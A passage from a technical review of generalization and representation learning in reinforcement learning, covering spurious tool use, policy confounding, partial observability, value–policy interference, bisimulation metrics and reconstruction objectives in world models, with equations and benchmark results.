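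Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to respond to irrelevant cues. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which running code is useful. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one experiment, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a web index reference. When the researchers put the same tag on school maths problems after training, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. The tag had never appeared on a maths problem in training, so searching in response to it had never lowered the reward on those problems.

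Putting tags that looked like code headers on the maths problems did not cause a comparable rise in the use of code on factual questions. The model had improved a lot at factual questions in training but hardly at all at maths, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. The tag's meaning also mattered, because code-like tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The model may already have associated web references with searching before this training.

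Changing the reward removed this behavior. With a 0.5-point penalty for each tool call that a second language model classified as unnecessary, the model searched on only 0.2% of the tagged school problems.

### Correlations that the agent creates itself

An agent's own routine can make one part of its experience predict another. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then receives a reward of 1 for walking to the goal of the same colour or −1 for walking to the wrong one. The agent can remember earlier observations, but once it always takes the upper route for green and the lower route for purple, it can rely on its location instead of remembering the signal.

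In the test, a new patch of ice pushes the agent from one route to the other, so an agent that relies on location goes to the wrong goal.

Nothing in the maze itself links location to colour, since an agent that wandered at random would visit both routes after either signal. Suau and colleagues define a representation Φ as confounded by a policy π if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

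or if the same mismatch occurs in predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward in states that the policy actually visits. On the right, "do" means considering every state with the same representation, including those the policy never reaches. If Φ contains only the location, the reward at the green goal is 1 on the left, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. On the right it can be 1 or −1.

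PPO's return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on fixed routes. DQN, which learns from a replay buffer of past steps, including those taken under earlier policies, did well in both versions. When the buffer held only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, DQN's performance on the ice declined too. Random actions during training prevented the decline for both algorithms in this maze, but they weren't always enough in another environment, Key2Door.

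*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) traced part of PPO's weakness to how it scales its updates. In Key2Door, the agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In this version, it observes its location and whether it has the key. During training, the agent starts near the key, so even one that acts at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the cell beside the door. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has it on 99.9% of those visits.

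PPO normally weights its updates by the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the situation as the agent represents it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Suppose the agent represents only its location. At the door, moving right has an action value Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it. For the random policy, the state value V is about 0.695, so the advantages (Q − V) are 0.305 and −0.695. For the policy that is right 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. The rare visit without the key therefore influences the network much more than an ordinary visit, which pushes the network toward using information about the key.

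In Key2Door and two other small environments, PPO agents that learned from advantages also did well when Suau forced them off their usual path, while agents that learned from raw action values did not. However, most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. This rescaling removed the benefit in Key2Door, which may explain why PPO failed in the earlier study. The correction also works only if the rare visits occur during training. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

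### Uncertainty about a new context

Some failures could remain even if the agent used all the right features. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained on a limited set of contexts can't be sure how to interpret a new one. Even when the observation contains everything the agent needs, it is in the same position as if part of the situation were hidden. They call this implicit partial observability.

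In one experiment, an agent trained with DQN saw a picture of an item of clothing and guessed its category until it was right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. It learned to label the training pictures correctly, so by the end of training it had no mistakes to recover from. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it made the same guess again at every step.

Suppose an agent's beliefs about three possible answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it keeps repeating its best guess, it succeeds half the time. If it rules out each wrong guess, it always succeeds by the third try, and the average number of tries is

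0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an endless run of wrong guesses loses 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. The agent that repeats itself therefore has an expected return of −50, compared with about −0.70 for the agent that rules out answers.

An agent without memory can't rule out answers it has already tried, but it can guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that its best policy is to choose each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief that the answer is correct. In this example, the probabilities are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and the agent needs 2.9 tries on average.

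The general version of the argument treats a new context as a draw from all the environments consistent with the agent's training. The agent doesn't know which one it is in, but events during the episode give it clues. The policy with the highest expected return usually needs memory to use those clues, or some randomness if it has no memory. Keshari's Miner agents fit this account, since they did much better on new levels when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most probable one.

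Randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty, so adding the same amount everywhere can fail badly. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on different samples of the training levels and penalizes disagreement between them. The final policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. An action that only one policy favours therefore remains likely.

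On new levels, LEEP beat PPO in three Procgen games and matched it in a fourth. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of its untrained starting policy, while LEEP's did not. The researchers chose games known to have a large gap between scores on training levels and new levels, so the benefit may be smaller in other games. LEEP chooses actions from the current observation alone, so these results don't test how much memory would help.

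### A value function that must recognize the level

Two levels can open with similar frames that have the same best action but different values. With γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1, a frame 10 steps from the reward has a value of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, and a frame 30 steps away has 0.99³⁰ = 0.74. If the right action is to move right in both, the policy can treat them alike, but an accurate value function has to distinguish them using some feature that differs between the levels, such as the colour of the background.

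A value function trained on reward can learn to rely on details that identify a particular level. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja, where a PPO agent finished one level in 24 steps and another in 50. The opening frames showed the same situation in different colours, but the agent predicted a higher value for the shorter level. PPO's policy and value function usually share an encoder, so the policy can also use the features that identify a level and may come to depend on them.

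PPO agents trained on more levels did better on new ones but predicted values less accurately. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because a larger set of levels is harder to memorize and also gives the policy more varied experience.

A more direct test gave the policy and the value function separate networks. In the resulting agent, DAAC, the policy network is also trained to predict advantages, which depend less than values do on how many steps remain. With PPO's score set at 100, DAAC scored 162 on new Procgen levels. PPG, which trains its policy network to predict values, scored 152 on new levels, although it did better than DAAC on the training levels (145 against 131). In four games, DAAC also beat a version with separate networks whose policy network predicted values, and a version with one network that predicted both values and advantages.

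In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what PPO's encoders learn when the policy and value function have separate ones. Compared with a shared encoder, the policy's encoder contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the value function's contained 35% more. The separate networks also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. Raileanu and Fergus had expected separation alone to make training much worse, because it had done so in an earlier experiment.

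Garcin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the generalization gap:

Gap ≤ √(2D² × I(Z; L) / |L|)

I(Z; L) is the information that the policy's features Z contain about the level, |L| is the number of training levels, and D depends on the range of possible returns. The limit grows with the square root of the information, so 20% less information lowers it by only about 11%. The actual gap may be well below the limit.

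Information about values isn't always harmful to the policy. The separate policy encoder contained 37% more of it than the shared encoder, even though it wasn't trained to predict values. Garcin and colleagues think this is because the value function affects which actions PPO reinforces, and so what the agent sees later. They also found that training PPG's policy encoder to predict values improved performance when the batches were large and varied. The harm seems to come from information that applies only to particular levels.

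The conflict also runs in the other direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the policy's loss dominates a shared encoder, the value estimates may become inaccurate and destabilize training.

### Learning values from other estimates

Many agents learn values by bootstrapping. They train the value estimate for a state towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, r + γV(s′), instead of waiting for the full return. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue that bootstrapping makes a network more likely to memorize states separately.

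Imagine two states that always follow each other, with true values of 10 and 8. We can describe these values as an average of 9 and a deviation of 1 in either direction. In a lookup table, which stores one value per state, bootstrapping for a time t multiplies the error in each part by

e^(−(1 − γλ)t)

where λ is 1 for the average and −1 for the deviation. With γ = 0.99, the error in the deviation shrinks at a rate of 1.99 and the error in the average at a rate of 0.01, about 200 times more slowly. Training on full returns would correct both at the same rate. Bootstrapping therefore learns sharp differences between neighbouring states long before it learns what they have in common.

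Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting these differences early makes a network less likely to generalize from one state to another. To test this, they updated a network on one state at a time and measured how its estimates for other states changed. In a lookup table, those other estimates wouldn't change at all. DQN agents became more like lookup tables as they trained on Atari games with frequent rewards, but not when they trained without rewards. In Procgen, a separate value network behaved more like a lookup table than the policy networks did, at least early in training. This is another reason value learning might harm a shared encoder.

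One remedy is to train a new network to copy the finished policy. In five Procgen games, the copies did significantly better on new levels than the original PPO agents, but the effect varied widely between games. Copying avoids bootstrapping and gives the network a fixed target, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

Bootstrapping has advantages too. It can make learning more stable by keeping updates separate, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) shows that bootstrapping can lead a representation to reflect how states follow one another.

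### What a better representation could fix

The conflict between the policy and the value function is the clearest reason to change the representation, because the conflict comes from the features they share. The effects of bootstrapping also arise partly in the encoder, so an auxiliary objective might counteract them.

Observational overfitting would also disappear if the encoder dropped the irrelevant features. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of PPO that receives only the four relevant features, so it can't use the eight misleading ones as shortcuts. But someone had to know which features to remove. If the timer and the agent's progress always match in training, the data alone may not show which one to keep.

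More varied data can break such a link. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned by imitation to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. When tested in front of that background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate to 84%.

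Fixing policy confounding also requires broader experience. An encoder can preserve the signal in the T-Maze, but the agent earns no more reward by using it if its routes never vary. When the agent is uncertain about a new context, a better encoder could make its first guess right more often. To recover from a wrong guess, the agent still needs memory or well-placed randomness, and training in which its first attempt sometimes fails.

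A learned world model can supply some of the extra variety. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recorded Procgen play, then trained agents entirely inside it, favouring starting points from which the agent seemed to have most to learn. These agents did better on unseen levels than agents trained with earlier methods. The method also varied the length of the imagined episodes, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of starting points alone.

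Adding variety at random is less reliable. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout with random disturbances. Agents that had trained without the disturbances sometimes beat agents that had trained with them. Those trained without disturbances did worse when they had explored different combinations of states and actions from the others, but otherwise did as well or better. Most of these agents used lookup tables, so the results show that noise can make a task harder to learn, but not how it affects what a neural network represents.

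## What should a representation keep, and what may it discard?

Song and colleagues could black out the timer in *Sonic the Hedgehog* because they knew it did not affect the game. An auxiliary objective that teaches an encoder to ignore such details needs a general definition of what is irrelevant. The usual definition depends on the reward, so a representation that keeps everything relevant to one goal can be useless for another.

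### Separating the state from the noise

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent walking along a path beside a pond. Its camera shows the path, ducks, ripples and changing light. The agent needs to know where it is on the path, but it doesn't need to know about the ducks, which follow patterns of their own that the agent doesn't affect.

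Their model, the exogenous block Markov decision process, assumes that each observation comes from a relevant state s and independent noise ξ, which change separately:

P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(ξ′ | ξ)

The reward depends only on the state s and the action a. Different combinations of s and the noise ξ never produce the same image, so a perfect encoder could recover s from the image alone. The noise doesn't have to be random. A video looping behind a robot counts as noise because the robot can't influence it and its content doesn't affect the reward.

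*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses an earlier, looser definition, in which exogenous variables can affect the agent's state as long as the agent can't affect them. Rain that makes a road slippery is exogenous under this definition, but in the later model it belongs in s.

Someone still has to decide which variables belong in s and which in ξ. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark of control tasks with visual distractors, puts the robot's joint positions and the goal's location in s, and the robot's colour, the background and the camera's viewpoint in ξ. This split works as long as no task depends on colour.

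### What a sufficient representation must predict

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, give two conditions under which a representation keeps enough information for optimal decisions:

1. The representation and the action predict the reward.
2. The representation and the action predict the next representation.

Neither condition is enough by itself. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, almost every cell gives a reward of 0, so an encoder could meet the first condition while giving most cells the same features. The second condition prevents this because a cell next to the goal can lead to the goal and a distant cell can't, so the two need different features. The same reasoning separates cells two steps away, then three, and so on. But the reward is needed to distinguish the goal in the first place, since an encoder that gives every observation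 the same features meets the second condition perfectly. As Efroni and colleagues point out, an agent that hasn't yet found any reward may merge all states into one.

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, turned the two conditions into losses and proved a limit on the error in the resulting action values:

|Q − Q̄| ≤ (L_R + γ·K·L_P) / (1 − γ)

Q is the true action value of a policy, and Q̄ is the learned model's estimate of it. L_R is the largest error in predicting the reward, L_P is the largest error in predicting the next representation, and K measures how sharply values can change between similar representations. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 and no other error, the values could be wrong by as much as 1. Small prediction errors can therefore lead to large value errors in long tasks.

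The two conditions don't require the encoder to drop anything. The full, unprocessed image meets both of them, ducks included.

### A distance that ignores noise

A bisimulation metric does call for noise to disappear. It measures how differently two observations x and y behave:

d(x, y) = max_a [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ·W(P(· | x, a), P(· | y, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in reward. The second is the Wasserstein distance W between the distributions over the next observation, discounted by γ. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because this defines d in terms of itself, d can be computed by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

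Luo and colleagues use this procedure to prove that two observations with the same s and different noise have a distance of zero:

1. At the start, their distance is zero because all distances are.
2. Suppose it is still zero after some number of rounds, for every pair that shares s. In the next round, the reward term is zero because the reward depends only on s and the action.
3. The next relevant state also depends only on s and the action. We can therefore match each possible next observation of x with one of y that has the same s′. By step 2, moving probability between them costs nothing, so the second term is zero too.

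Gelada and colleagues give an example from the Atari game Asteroids, where the asteroids' colours vary at random without affecting play. Under the metric, the distance between two screens that differ only in those colours is zero. The best achievable returns from two observations never differ by more than the distance d between them.

In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder so that the distance between two sets of features matched an estimate of d. Their method, DBC, performed well when videos played behind simulated robots. In a driving simulator, the DBC agent travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learned from reward alone.

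### The blue key

Suppose a room contains a blue key on the left and a red key on the right. Either key opens the door, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for opening it. Colour affects neither the reward nor how anything moves, so swapping the two colours gives a room at distance zero from the first. An encoder can give both rooms the same features without reducing the reward the agent can earn.

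Now freeze the encoder and change the goal to "fetch the blue key". The episode ends when the agent picks up either key, and the blue one is on the left half the time. The new policy receives the same features in both rooms, so it must go left with the same probability p in both. Its chance of success is

½·p + ½·(1 − p) = ½

Further training on top of the frozen encoder cannot improve on this. Under the new reward, the distance between the two rooms is no longer zero. If the agent stands directly between the keys, a step to the left earns 1 in one room and 0 in the other, so the distance is at least 1.

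Relevance therefore depends on a set of goals. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call a representation φ sufficient for a set of reward functions if, for every reward function r in the set and every action a,

φ(x) = φ(y) implies Q*_r(x, a) = Q*_r(y, a)

where Q*_r is the action value under the best policy for r. If the set contains only the door, colour can go. If it also contains the blue key, colour must stay. Adding goals never reduces what the encoder has to keep. If any goal at all might come up, including one about the ducks, the encoder can't safely drop anything that the agent could predict.

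Zhang and colleagues argue that DBC's representation should carry over to a new reward that depends on some or all of the same causes as the old one. Features learned for walking should therefore work for running, but not for picking up objects, which a walking robot can ignore. They froze an encoder trained on walking and successfully used it to train new policies for standing and running. This was a favourable test because all three tasks depend on the robot's own body.

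An encoder trained on one task may discard information that a new task needs, even when the two rewards share causes. Suppose an agent earns a point at each step for every coin in either of two boxes, and can add coins to either box. Three coins on the left and one on the right are then equivalent to one on the left and three on the right, so the encoder may keep only the total. If a new task rewards only coins on the left, the total isn't enough, although the count on the left also affected the original reward.

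### Which objectives keep the colour?

Rakelly and colleagues compared three objectives that don't use reward. The first, forward information, measures how much the current representation Z and action A reveal about the next representation Z′:

forward information = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If the blue key is equally likely to be on either side and the keys' colours don't change, including the blue key's side in the representation adds 1 bit to the first term. It adds nothing to the second, because the current representation already gives the side. An encoder that maximizes forward information must therefore keep the colour. Rakelly and colleagues proved that such an encoder is sufficient for every reward function.

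In the same calculation, visual noise that is new in every frame adds equally to both terms, so the encoder can drop it. One drawback is that the encoder has to keep a looping video, because the video is predictable. Another is that if the blue key is always on the left in training, its side adds 0 bits, so the encoder need not record it.

The second objective leaves out the action and measures how much one representation reveals about a later one. It also keeps the keys' colours, but it can lose anything that the agent resets with a single action, such as whether a gripper is open. The third, inverse information, measures how well the representations before and after a move reveal which action the agent took. Colour doesn't help identify the action, so the encoder may drop it.

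| Objective | Does it require the encoder to record which key is blue? |
|---|---|
| Predict reward and the next representation, with the door as the goal | No |
| Match the bisimulation metric, with the door as the goal | No, an exact match excludes it |
| Maximize forward information | Yes, if the side varied in training |
| Predict later representations without the action | Yes, if the side varied in training |
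| Infer the action | No |
| Reconstruct the image exactly | Yes, if the side varied in training |
| Give the same features after random recolouring | No, it pushes colour out |

Rakelly and colleagues tested the theory in a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and trained a SAC agent on top. The encoder trained with inverse information recorded the fruit's position poorly, because the agent doesn't control the fruit, and the agent learned more slowly and collected less reward. In a version with a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit, the encoder trained without actions did no better than chance at recording whether the gripper was open. Forward information worked in both versions. Adding randomly coloured circles to the background widened the gaps between the encoders.

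Other methods keep only what the agent can control. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm runs different sequences of actions and trains a classifier to guess, from the final image, which sequence the agent followed. If "left, right" and "right, left" lead to the same place, the classifier can't tell them apart, so the algorithm treats them as equivalent. The classifier also learns to ignore the ducks, because they carry no information about the agent's actions. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) also infers actions over several steps, while *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) builds a bisimulation-like metric from what the agent can control instead of from reward. Such representations aren't tied to one reward, so they could serve many goals about where things end up, but they would still lose the key's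 colour, which the agent can't change.

### Does a metric loss filter noise in practice?

Luo and colleagues compared DBC and four other metric-learning methods with two baselines, plain SAC and DeepMDP. The tests covered 34 simulated control tasks in 370 combinations of task and noise. In 20 of the tasks, the agents received measurements such as joint angles mixed with random numbers. In the other 14, they received images with altered backgrounds.

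Earlier studies had mostly judged these methods by their returns. Luo and colleagues also measured how well each encoder filtered out noise:

denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the features of two observations with the same relevant state and different noise. N is the average distance between the features of two observations drawn at random. If P = 1 and N = 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that filters out all the noise has P = 0 and scores 1. The factor doesn't show whether the encoder kept enough relevant information, because an encoder that records only one relevant fact would also score 1.

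DBC did worst overall, despite its good results in 2020. SAC and DeepMDP were strong baselines. SimSR did best on most tasks with numerical inputs, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. But Luo and colleagues reused RAP's published settings, and they say one of those settings almost disables its metric learning.

Much of SimSR's success came from two components other than its metric loss. One was self-prediction, the second of the conditions above, and SimSR did much worse without it. The other was normalization, which keeps the features on a standard scale. Luo and colleagues added a form of normalization to DeepMDP, which has no metric loss. Its score on a hard task of turning an object with a simulated finger rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, slightly above SimSR's 885, and its score on a task with a running four-legged robot rose from 381 to 891.

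The researchers trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data collected by a SAC agent. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't help.

The proof that noise has zero distance applies to the exact metric, which covers every action. That metric is hard to compute, so practical methods use only the actions the current policy would take. Suppose two actions are equally good in the long run but give different immediate rewards. An optimal policy could choose one in front of a red wall and the other in front of a blue wall. The practical metric would then assign a positive distance to two observations that differ only in the wall's color.

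These results don't rule out a benefit in other settings. Toso and colleagues added a bisimulation encoder to a planner with frozen pretrained features, and it prevented most of the performance loss from a new maze background. Luo and colleagues tested only SAC-based agents that trained their own encoders, mostly on tasks that involve moving a simulated body.

The type of background also mattered. Greyscale videos, the usual test in earlier work, were barely harder than a plain background. All the methods struggled when they trained on one still background image and were tested on another, probably because the background had never changed during training. In every test, the goal and the reward stayed the same.

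### Splitting features into content and style

A recent method tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features explicitly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, split the features into "content" and "style", and the policy receives only the content. They alter each training image by blending in another picture or by applying a random filter that changes its colours and textures. Three losses then shape the features:

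- The content of the original image and of the altered copy must match.
- The content of the altered copy and the style of the original must together reproduce the encoder's features for the original.
- The content of the altered copy, together with the action, must predict the content of the next original image.

The method, T2RD, had the best score in 9 of 15 tests with new colours or video backgrounds, and in 7 of 8 tests with a simulated robot arm. On the hardest video backgrounds, it scored 725 at swinging up and balancing a pole, compared with 544 for the next best method. But it scored 444 on walking, where the best method scored 739.

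Part of the advantage came from combining two kinds of image alteration. In an object-spinning task with the hardest backgrounds, T2RD scored 833 with both kinds, 464 with blending alone and 227 with the filter alone. The score of an older method, SVEA, rose from 335 to 650 when it used both. The third loss, meant to make the content relevant to the task, made little difference to the robot arm's performance. Removing it lowered the average score on inserting a peg into a box from about 156 to 146, a small change given how much the results varied between runs.

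Wang and colleagues tested changed colours, textures and backgrounds, but not changed goals. T2RD would probably handle the blue key badly. The random filter changes the keys' colours, so the first loss trains the content to exclude colour, and the policy never receives the style. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that T2RD may discard crucial information when a task depends on style, as when an agent navigates by the texture of the ground.

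A new policy could also receive the style features, but they might not contain the colour either. The second loss reproduces the encoder's own features, so it can't recover anything the encoder has dropped. Reconstructing the image itself would create pressure to keep the colour, but when Wang and colleagues tried that, the score on the spinning task fell from 833 to 486.

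## Does learning to reconstruct observations help?

In reconstruction, a second network has to reproduce each image from the encoder's features. Its main appeal is that it pushes the encoder to keep details such as the colour of a key, even when the current task doesn't need them. It also needs no reward, and nobody has to decide in advance what is relevant. But training favours whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, and a goal that takes up little of the image contributes little to that error.

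### How the loss works

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an observation o into features z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an image ô. In the simplest version, training lowers the average squared error over the n pixel values:

L_rec = (1/n) Σ (o_i − ô_i)²

The features contain far fewer numbers than the image, so the encoder can't just copy it. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, compressed three successive colour frames of 84×84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers, into 50. Their agent, SAC+AE, adds a decoder to a SAC agent, so the encoder learns from both the reconstruction error and errors in the estimated action values.

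In a Dreamer-style world model, the decoder is part of a larger loop:

1. The model updates a memory h from its previous memory, features and action.
2. The encoder combines h with the new image to produce the features z.
3. A predictor guesses z from h alone, without seeing the image.
4. Using h and z, one head predicts the reward, another predicts whether the episode continues, and the decoder redraws the image.

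The loss adds up the errors:

L = L_image + L_reward + L_continue + β·L_prediction

L_prediction measures the mismatch between steps 2 and 3, and β sets its weight. The policy then trains on imagined sequences, which contain features from the predictor and no images, so if the features leave out the goal, the imagined sequences do too.

### Why a small goal can disappear

When a reconstruction loss weights all pixels equally, an encoder with limited capacity may reduce the loss more by recording the exact shade of a wall than by recording where the goal is. Suppose the goal is a 4×4 square in a 64×64 image and a wall covers half the image. The goal covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels, or 0.39%, so the wall has 128 times as much weight in the loss. With mean squared error and pixel values from 0 to 1, leaving out a white goal on a black floor adds 0.0039 to the loss. Drawing the wall too bright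 by 0.09 adds about the same amount (0.5 × 0.09² ≈ 0.004).

However, area only matters for things that vary. The decoder can store an unchanging wall in its weights, like the goal that never moves in the toy grid, so the features don't need to encode it. Large things that change, such as a robot's moving body or a video playing behind it, compete most for space in the features.

In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) shrank the important objects in five DMC tasks to test the effect of size. For example, the target for a robot arm was a third of its usual size, and the ball that the agent must catch in a cup was a twelfth. Their agent is DreamerV3 without the decoder. A replacement loss trains the model's state to match the encoder's output for the current image and discourages features from duplicating information.

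R2-Dreamer did about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 ordinary DMC tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and much better with the shrunken objects. It also trained 1.59 times as fast, because it avoids the heavy computation of reconstructing images.

Removing the decoder was not enough to match R2-Dreamer on the shrunken objects. TD-MPC2 and DreamerPro don't reconstruct images either, and both did worse. These two methods shift their training images at random, and R2-Dreamer's score fell when Morihira and colleagues added such shifts. Moving an image by a few pixels matters more when the target is that small.

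### Learning speed and final scores

Early results were discouraging. When Jaderberg and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to A3C, the algorithm underlying UNREAL, agents on three maze levels learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the image would change worked better, and learning to cause such changes worked best. The researchers suspected that reconstruction made the network focus on irrelevant scenery, because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

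In the same year, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, pretrained encoders on images from random play in six Atari games, then trained the agents on reward. One method was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds random noise to the features and penalizes the amount of information they carry. Another combined three tasks: predicting the reward, spotting a frame that was out of sequence, and inferring the agent's actions. These are the returns as a percentage of those without pretraining:

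| Game | VAE | Three combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100 | 101 |
| Qbert | 82 | 111 |
| Seaquest | 99 | 102 |
| Space Invaders | 107 | 105 |
| BeamRider | 51 | 99 |
| Breakout | 62 | 110 |

Shelhamer and colleagues called the VAE "mostly harmful". The VAE's loss may not be the only cause, because random play covers only a narrow part of a game. Pretraining only on spotting the misplaced frame, which involves no reconstruction, also cut returns to 61% in BeamRider and 37% in Breakout.

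SAC+AE made a better case for reconstruction three years later. Yarats and colleagues began with tasks in which reward alone taught the encoder very little. SAC scored 974 at making a simulated figure walk when given the figure's joint positions and velocities, but only 33 when given images.

They first alternated between training a VAE on the images and training the agent on the VAE's features. The agent learned faster than before but still fell short of one that received positions and velocities. When they also let the agent's own losses change the VAE's encoder, training became unstable. They traced the instability to the VAE's random noise and to the policy's gradients, which kept altering an encoder that the value function also used. SAC+AE therefore uses an autoencoder without noise and blocks the policy's gradients from reaching the encoder's convolutional layers. It greatly outperformed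 SAC from images and matched the leading model-based agents of the time. So reconstruction can make learning from images more reliable, but it can also make training unstable, depending on how it is combined with the agent's own losses.

World models depend even more on a rich training signal when rewards are rare. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, compared versions of Dreamer in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to achievements that agents seldom reach:

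| Main signal for learning features | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction (DreamerV3) | 14.5 |
| None in place of reconstruction | 3.2 |
| Matching altered views of an image (DreamerPro) | 4.7 |
| Predicting actions and values (MuDreamer) | 7.3 |
| Predicting the features of the next image (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2 |

The model in the second row still learned to predict rewards and its own next state, but this was far from enough. Dreamer-CDP's lead over DreamerV3 is not statistically significant, and DreamerV3 collected more total reward (11.7 against 9.8). Hauri and Zenke took the DreamerV3 and DreamerPro figures from earlier papers. Still, the results suggest that a world model doesn't need reconstruction if something equally informative replaces it, and that two earlier replacements fell well short.

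### Backgrounds that change during training

Reconstruction does worst when something large and irrelevant keeps moving. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) trained three versions of Dreamer on three DMC tasks. One reconstructed images, one used a contrastive objective to pick out the correct future image's features from those of other images, and one predicted future features without this comparison.

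All three versions reached similar scores with a plain background. With coloured balls bouncing behind the robot, the contrastive version matched or beat reconstruction on two of the three tasks. With natural videos, it clearly did better on all three tasks, while the reconstructing agent made little progress. The third version failed with both the balls and the videos, so removing the decoder is not enough to protect an agent from background distractions. These were small experiments, with three seeds each.

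They also cast doubt on an older explanation of why distractions hurt some agents. Yarats and colleagues had found that bouncing balls badly hurt two model-based agents, PlaNet and SLAC, but not SAC+AE. Since all three reconstruct images, they blamed predicting a noisy future. But Li's contrastive agent also predicts the future, and it coped. PlaNet and SLAC more likely struggled because they had to predict the future in a state that reconstruction had filled with irrelevant detail.

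Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, looked directly for this detail in DreamerV3's features. They placed a geometric shape on random video frames and let the agent's actions change its form, size and colour. The shape's position was random at every step, so recording it didn't help prediction, but the features recorded it almost perfectly. When the model predicted 15 steps ahead, it failed to track the form, which it could have predicted from the actions.

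One remedy is to reconstruct only part of the image. *Segment to Focus* (2026), which trains models to infer actions from video, does so by restricting the pixel loss to a masked region. It reports that a model with an ordinary pixel loss reproduced the background video and even the camera shake. With the masked loss, the model reconstructed the agent sharply but blurred the rest.

StarWM instead trains an attention module to select regions that help to infer the agent's actions or that stay consistent over time, and the main decoder reconstructs only those regions. A separate decoder handles the rest, and the world model never receives its features. The reconstruction loss can't change which regions the module selects, so the module won't select a large background just because it is hard to reconstruct.

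This worked well for a robot's own body but less well for goals. In a task with a fixed target, StarWM scored 690 when the background consisted of random frames and 391 when it was a continuous video. The video was as consistent over time as the target, and the attention module apparently followed it instead. Adding reward prediction to the module's training raised the score with the video background to 789. In the ball-and-cup task, where the agent moves the ball only indirectly, reward prediction raised the scores from about 100 to about 300. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent can't learn from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters. It can learn this from reward, but only for the current task.

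### Backgrounds that are new in the test

An agent that trains in front of a plain background faces a different problem, because nothing in its training teaches it to ignore a video. In *Dream to Generalize*, Ha, Kim and Kim (2025) built an agent called Dr. G by replacing Dreamer's reconstruction with contrastive losses and a loss for inferring actions. After training on plain backgrounds, Dr. G scored 782 at walking in front of unfamiliar videos, while Dreamer scored 1.

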